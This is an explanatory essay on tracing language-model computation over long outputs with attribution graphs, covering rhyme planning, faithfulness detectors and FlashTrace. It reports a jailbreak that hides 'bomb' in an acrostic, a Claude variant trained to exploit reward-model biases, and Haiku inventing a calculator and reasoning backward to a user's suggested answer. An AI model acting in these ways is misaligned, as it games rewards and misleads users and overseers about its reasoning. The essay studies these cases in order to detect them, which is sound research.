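An attribution graph explains one output token, so a 200-token answer needs 200 graphs. Suppose the prompt has 20 tokens and each token has 235 active features, the average for Claude 3.5 Haiku's transcoder. The graph for the first output token then starts from 4,700 active features. The graph for the last output token starts from more than 51,000, because the text before it is 219 tokens long. The number of possible edges grows with the square of the number of active features, so the last graph has about 120 times as many possible edges as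 the first.

The 200 graphs overlap a great deal. A transformer's activity at one position doesn't depend on later positions, so the features there and the edges into them stay the same as the model generates more tokens. Software could compute these features and edges once and add only the newest position each time. But it would have to prune each graph separately, because a node's influence depends on the target token.

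Pruned graphs may also grow more slowly than you would expect from the raw numbers. Lindsey and colleagues often found nodes in all layers at the last position of a pruned graph, but only in the early layers at positions before it. They also found that a feature is often active on many neighbouring tokens, with similar edges at each one, so a reader could merge the copies.

The reading time is harder to reduce. Lindsey and colleagues say that reading a graph usually takes one or two hours when the method works. At that rate, reading a graph for each token of a 200-token answer would take 200 to 400 hours, before any interventions are run. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a summary for general readers, Anthropic expects that tracing the thousands of words of reasoning newer models write will take both a better method and better ways of making sense of its results,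 perhaps with help from AI.

### When the model's own words become causes

A model's earlier output becomes part of its input, so many paths in a graph for the 150th token lead back to words the model wrote itself. Finding out why it wrote them requires more graphs. If the software picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, some of those words are also partly due to chance, which graphs can't explain.

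One of the March 2025 case studies of Haiku shows how much can depend on a written word. A user hides the word "bomb" in the first letters of four words and asks how to make one. Haiku writes "BOMB", begins to give instructions and then refuses in its next sentence. Lindsey and colleagues traced several tokens of this answer.

In the graph for "BOMB", separate paths extract the letters and add to the output independently. No feature combines the letters into the idea of a bomb, so the features for harmful requests have nothing to respond to until the word is in the text.

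The graphs for the next few tokens show mostly copying and grammar. They don't show why Haiku didn't refuse at that point, because the features that would have caused a refusal were inactive or nearly inactive. The researchers suspected that Haiku had not yet connected the word "bomb" with the request for instructions. Activating a "make a bomb" feature on the "BOMB" token, at ten times the activation it reached later in the answer, could make Haiku refuse immediately, but only when attention patterns were free to change.

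Haiku begins its eventual refusal with "However". In that graph, features for harmful requests combine with features for the start of a new sentence. When the researchers set the new-sentence features to zero and froze attention, Haiku mostly refused without first writing "However". When they let attention change, it kept complying. The new-sentence features therefore affect the response mainly through attention, which the graph leaves out.

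Explaining these few sentences took several graphs and interventions, and the graphs still left out an important part of the mechanism. A graph for the first word could not have explained the later refusal, because the model had not yet written the text that triggered it.

### No single logit for the answer

When several continuations are equally acceptable, no single logit represents the answer. Suppose a model is about to write a letter declining an invitation, and gives "Unfortunately", "Sorry", "Thank" and "I" a probability of 25% each as the first word. Features that favour declining may raise all four logits equally, in which case they have no direct effect on the difference between any two of them, even though they determine that the letter is a refusal. A researcher could trace all four logits together, but would need a list of every opening that leads to a refusal, and some of these,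 such as "Thank", might also begin an acceptance.

There is no general rule for choosing the decisive token. Haiku learned in training to begin refusals with "I apologize", so Lindsey and colleagues could use "I" as a good proxy for the decision to refuse, but few other decisions have such a regular opening.

They faced a harder choice with a variant of Claude that other researchers had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The variant tries to get high scores from reward models, the programs that rate a model's answers during training, by exploiting their supposed biases. One supposed bias favours answers on legal topics that tell the user to call 9-1-1, the American emergency number. When a user asked for the top law schools, the variant listed five and then added a reminder to call 9-1-1 after witnessing a crime.

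The researchers traced the first word after the list, where the model changes the subject, and sampled 50 continuations from that point. Of these, 42% mentioned 9-1-1 and 56% encouraged the user to vote, which is another supposed bias. In the graph, features for the biases combine with features for law to promote openings such as "remember" and "by the way", along with features for 9-1-1 and voting. When the researchers inhibited the bias features, 6% of 50 new samples mentioned 9-1-1 and none mentioned voting.

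This is a good way to test a claim about longer text. The graph explains only one word, while the samples show what happens to the rest of the answer, however the model phrases it. But the researchers already knew about the hidden goal, and they could tell where to look from the abrupt change of subject. In an ordinary page of advice, the important choice may not be visible in the text.

### Planning a rhyme

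A graph for one word sometimes shows that the model prepared for that word several tokens earlier. The best evidence comes from a couplet. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

In the graph for "rabbit", important paths ran through the line break before the second line. Features for the sound of "it" promoted features for "rabbit" and "habit", which were active at the line break. These in turn promoted "say rabbit" features at the end of the second line. The researchers had instead expected improvisation, in which the model writes the line without a planned ending and selects a word that fits both the rhyme and the meaning only when it gets there.

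When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Haiku wrote a different line ending in "habit". When they injected a feature for "green" from another poem, the line ended in "green". They also tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" while activating "green" at different tokens, and this affected the last word only when they did it at the line break.

The planned word also influenced the words before it. In a graph for the word "like", the "rabbit" features promoted features for comparisons, which helped lead the line to "a starving rabbit". Suppressing the "rabbit" features changed this wording to suit "habit".

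To see whether the effect was limited to one couplet, the researchers injected "rabbit" and "green" into 25 randomly chosen poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. One of their published successes for "rabbit" ends in "hare", which suggests that the feature represents the animal as well as the word. Many of the injected endings don't rhyme. For example, after a line ending in "fall", Haiku wrote a line ending in "green".

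The 70% figure therefore measures how well an artificial plan can control the line, not how often Haiku plans without an intervention. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or Haiku may not have planned.

Even in the successful example, the plan reaches only seven words ahead. Haiku seems to represent "rabbit" and "habit" as separate options, each with its own features. Lindsey and colleagues doubt that this approach can work for more complex plans, since a model can't have a ready-made feature for every possible paragraph. They presume that such plans combine several features, but how this works is an open question.

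### Looking for plans in open models

Outside researchers can't repeat the experiment on Haiku, because its weights aren't public. Their tests on open models give a mixed picture.

Hanna and Ameisen studied couplets in Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They replaced features that represent the rhyming sound at the end of the first line with features for another sound, at seven times their original activation. In the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, this changed the rhyme at the end of the next line. The researchers call this forward planning. They did not find backward planning, in which the planned word shapes the text leading up to it. The intervention did change the words in between, but such a change is not enough to show that the model was preparing for a particular ending.

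This result is weaker evidence of planning than the Haiku experiment, because changing the rhyme sound in the first line should change the ending whether or not the model planned a word. Even a model that chooses its rhyme at the last moment has to retrieve the sound to match. In the Haiku experiment, researchers changed features for a particular word, and the effect was specific to the line break.

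*Where's the Plan?* (2026) uses probes, simple classifiers trained to read information from a model's activity. The researchers trained them on 1,000 synthetic couplets and tested them on another 200. In larger Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, probes could predict the rhyme well from activity at the last word of the first line or at the line break, and much less well from later positions in the second line. In smaller models, this information was not clearly present at the line break. This fits the idea that planning develops with scale. But a probe shows only that information is available, and a model may not use it.

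*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) provides the clearest negative result. It repeated the Haiku tests on open models with publicly available cross-layer transcoders. Across 444 pairs and 8,640 generated lines, no intervention at the line break changed the rhyme. These interventions strongly affected the next token, but the effect disappeared before the end of the line. The same features did change the rhyme when the researchers activated them just before the rhyming word. A test without features or a transcoder also found no plan at the line break, so poor features are unlikely to explain the result. The researchers conclude that these models select the rhyme when they generate it.

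They estimate that Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models they tested. The negative result therefore doesn't contradict the Haiku study, but it shows that we can't assume every language model that can rhyme plans this way.

Plans may also be unusually easy to find in rhyme. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) examined small transformers for similar evidence in computer code and cooking, but neither subject had the distinct groups of features that the method requires. The researchers suggest that poems and nursery rhymes are common enough on the web for models to develop special features for rhyming sounds. Models might still plan code or recipes, but in a form that transcoders don't separate into features the method can use.

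### Explanations and the circuits behind them

When asked how it adds 36 and 59, Haiku describes carrying the 1, but this doesn't match its circuit. Lindsey and colleagues also traced the answer in the conversation where they asked for this description. That graph had the same addition features as the graph for the plain sum, and no carrying step.

The researchers attribute the mismatch to training. Haiku learned to explain addition by imitating explanations people wrote, but it learned to add through a separate process that gave it no description of the resulting method. A fluent explanation is therefore poor evidence of how a model reached an answer.

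Reasoning that a model writes before its answer is different, because it becomes input for the tokens that follow. It can influence the answer even if it misdescribes where the intermediate results came from. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples in Haiku:

- **Faithful reasoning.** One step required the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that Haiku reached its result by computing the square root of 64, so the written step matched the internal one.
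- **Invented reasoning.** Another problem required the cosine of 23,423, which Haiku can't compute directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no sign of a calculation.
- **Backward reasoning.** For the same cosine, the user claimed to have worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. Haiku was going to multiply the cosine by 5, so it divided 4 by 5 and presented the result, 0.8, as the cosine.

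In the third example, the written 0.8 does lead to the final answer of 4, but the model's working falsely suggests that 0.8 came from calculating a cosine.

Interventions supported this account. When the researchers inhibited the features for 4, 5 or division by 5, Haiku moved away from 0.8. When they changed the answer suggested by the user, Haiku's reasoning always arrived at the new suggestion in the cosine problem and always reached the correct answer in the square-root problem. This second test doesn't require access to the model's internals, but the graph shows how the suggestion affected the reasoning.

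The interpretation of the invented case is less certain, because a transcoder misses part of the model's activity. Haiku could have used some general knowledge, such as the fact that cosines of random numbers are often close to 1 or −1. The graph for the backward case doesn't show why Haiku attended to the user's suggestion. The researchers chose artificial problems and had a clear idea of what they would find, so these examples don't show how well the method would detect misleading reasoning in ordinary use.

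### Circuits for sentences of reasoning

Checking written reasoning by hand would be far too slow for everyday use, so Shen, Tan and colleagues built an automatic detector called CIE-Scorer (*Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, 2026). It treats each sentence of the reasoning as a unit and traces only a few tokens in each one.

To choose these tokens, the software first measures the model's uncertainty at each position, using the entropy

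$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log p_j$$

where $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$. Entropy is low when one token is almost certain, and the software discards the positions with the lowest values. It then replaces each remaining token with an alternative and lets the model finish the sentence again. The token's necessity is

$$N = \lambda D_{\text{sent}} + (1-\lambda) D_{\text{traj}}$$

Here $D_{\text{sent}}$ measures how much the meaning of the sentence changes, $D_{\text{traj}}$ measures how much the model's later predictions change, and $\lambda$ sets their relative weight. After rescaling both $N$ and $H$ to lie between 0 and 1, the software calculates the token's importance:

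$$I = N(1 + \beta H)$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, a token with a necessity of 0.8 and an entropy of 0.5 scores 1.0. A connecting word with a necessity of 0.2 scores only 0.3, even if its entropy is 1. This prevents the detector from selecting words merely because the model could have phrased the sentence differently.

For each sentence, the software traces a graph from the last selected token and allows only selected tokens as sources. A neural network compresses this graph into a list of numbers. A second list contains the model's average activity at layer 15 across the sentence's tokens. The software then connects the sentences in two larger graphs, one from each kind of list, and measures the distance between these two graphs. If the distance is above a threshold, the software classifies the reasoning as unfaithful.

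Shen and colleagues tested the detector on reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, using four datasets in which people had labelled each piece of reasoning as faithful or unfaithful. They compared it with 11 baselines, including random guessing, deleting or altering steps, and asking another language model to judge the text. F1 in this table combines how many unfaithful cases a method finds with how often its warnings are right. The baseline columns give the best result of any baseline on that measure:

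| Dataset | Accuracy, CIE-Scorer | Accuracy, best baseline | F1, CIE-Scorer | F1, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LogicQA | 69.0% | 57.5% | 60.8% | 59.4% |
| TruthfulQA | 78.0% | 68.0% | 71.5% | 67.3% |
| AQuA | 77.0% | 73.7% | 72.8% | 70.3% |
| HLE-Bio | 78.0% | 70.2% | 79.7% | 76.2% |

The AQuA and HLE-Bio figures may be unreliable, because another table in the paper largely swaps them. The reported 5.4-point accuracy gain on AQuA also doesn't match the results shown here.

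The gains in F1 are modest: on three of the datasets, the best baseline was a language model that read only the text, and it scored 1.4 to 4.2 points below CIE-Scorer. The benefit of selecting tokens is clearer in the comparison with CRV, an earlier circuit-based detector that traces every token. CRV ran out of memory on two of the four datasets, while Shen and colleagues could process all four on one chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. Their method traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than CRV and used about half as much memory.

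The detector may score well because it has learned internal patterns that accompany suspicious-looking text, not because it measures a gap between the text and the computation. During training, it learns to make the distance small for reasoning that people labelled faithful and large for reasoning they labelled unfaithful. They based the labels on visible signs in the text, not on the model's circuits. The detector also transferred poorly between AQuA, which contains algebra problems, and the other datasets, so part of what it learned seems to depend on the subject.

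### Judging an answer by the shape of its graph

Other researchers ignore what the features mean and look only at how the graph is connected. *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) does this for systems that search a collection of documents and add the passages they find to the prompt. These systems can give a wrong answer even when the passages contain the right one.

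The researchers used three datasets of questions that require facts from more than one passage. Llama 3 8B Instruct wrote out its reasoning and an answer, and another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, judged whether the answer was correct. For each dataset, the researchers collected attribution graphs for 500 correct and 500 wrong answers. They summed the contributions of all the features at each token, so the nodes in their graphs represent tokens instead of concepts.

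Graphs for correct answers tended to have longer paths and more connections, and their influence was less concentrated on a single node. Wrong answers relied more on the early layers. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the model was matching the question to similar-looking text instead of combining evidence from several places.

They then trained a classifier on half of the graphs from each dataset and tested it on the other half. On average, its accuracy was 11.53% higher than that of their only baseline, in which the model judged its own answer by choosing between "Yes" and "No". The improvement suggests that a graph's shape contains useful information about errors, but it doesn't establish that deep, well-connected graphs cause correct answers. Longer texts tend to produce larger graphs with longer paths, so answer length would be a useful additional baseline.

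Guo and colleagues built a set of 667 questions whose passages included both helpful and distracting text. When the model answered wrongly, the question's tokens had influenced one another less than when it answered correctly. In the early layers, they therefore strengthened attention between question tokens and weakened attention to the retrieved passages. In later layers, they strengthened the question's influence on the words the model was writing. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 61.6%, or about 34 more correct answers. This is some causal evidence that the model had attended too little to the question, but most of the wrong answers remained.

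### Coarser units or better tools

In a post on the forum LessWrong, Bogdan and Macar argue that researchers should study written reasoning one sentence at a time. A text usually has 10 to 30 times fewer sentences than tokens, so a 200-token answer would have only about 7 to 20 sentences. Their method samples alternative continuations rather than tracing features. It stops the model before a sentence, samples 100 continuations, and compares the final answers of those that keep the sentence's meaning with those that change it. If 80% of the first group and 30% of the second reach the right answer, the sentence matters a great deal.

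Resampling can handle multiple acceptable wordings because it counts final answers instead of comparing logits. It can also show that an ordinary-looking sentence had a large effect on the final answer, but not why the model wrote that sentence or which internal steps connect it to the answer.

Better algorithms can remove some of the obstacles without changing the unit of analysis. *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces FlashTrace, a faster way to measure how much each input token contributed to a long output. For an output of $M$ tokens and a total text of $N$ tokens, older methods need a number of operations proportional to $M \cdot N$. FlashTrace handles a whole span of output in a single pass, which can reduce computation time from hours to seconds.

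FlashTrace also traces an answer's support back through the model's written reasoning to the original prompt. Suppose 80% of an answer's support comes from a sentence of reasoning, and 90% of that sentence's support comes from a number in the prompt. A method that stops at the sentence would give the number little or no credit. Tracing one step further gives it 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, of the answer's support. FlashTrace traces contributions from tokens, not features, so it shows which part of the input mattered but doesn't identify concepts or intermediate steps inside the model.

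The cost of computing and labelling graphs will probably keep falling. Patel and colleagues paid about 60 cents to label a large graph automatically, so labelling 200 would cost about $120. But faster tools would still produce 200 separate explanations, and someone would have to decide which tokens matter and which differences in wording to ignore. This is a reason to start with a coarser unit, even if feature tracing becomes cheap.

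Coarser units lose much of the detail that makes feature circuits informative. The graphs of retrieval-based answers have no node for an intermediate idea such as "Texas", and CIE-Scorer turns its circuits into lists of numbers that people can't read. It makes more sense to find a decisive sentence with the coarser methods and then trace features at the token where its alternatives diverge. Researchers could check the result by changing those features and sampling complete answers, as they did for the model with the hidden goal.

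Such a search is not yet a complete inspection. The studies of written reasoning and retrieval used open models with about 8 billion parameters, so they don't establish how well the same methods would work on the leading models of 2026. Lindsey and colleagues also warn that their method could easily miss a computation that matters for safety, so they would count finding no problem as only very modest evidence that a model was safe.
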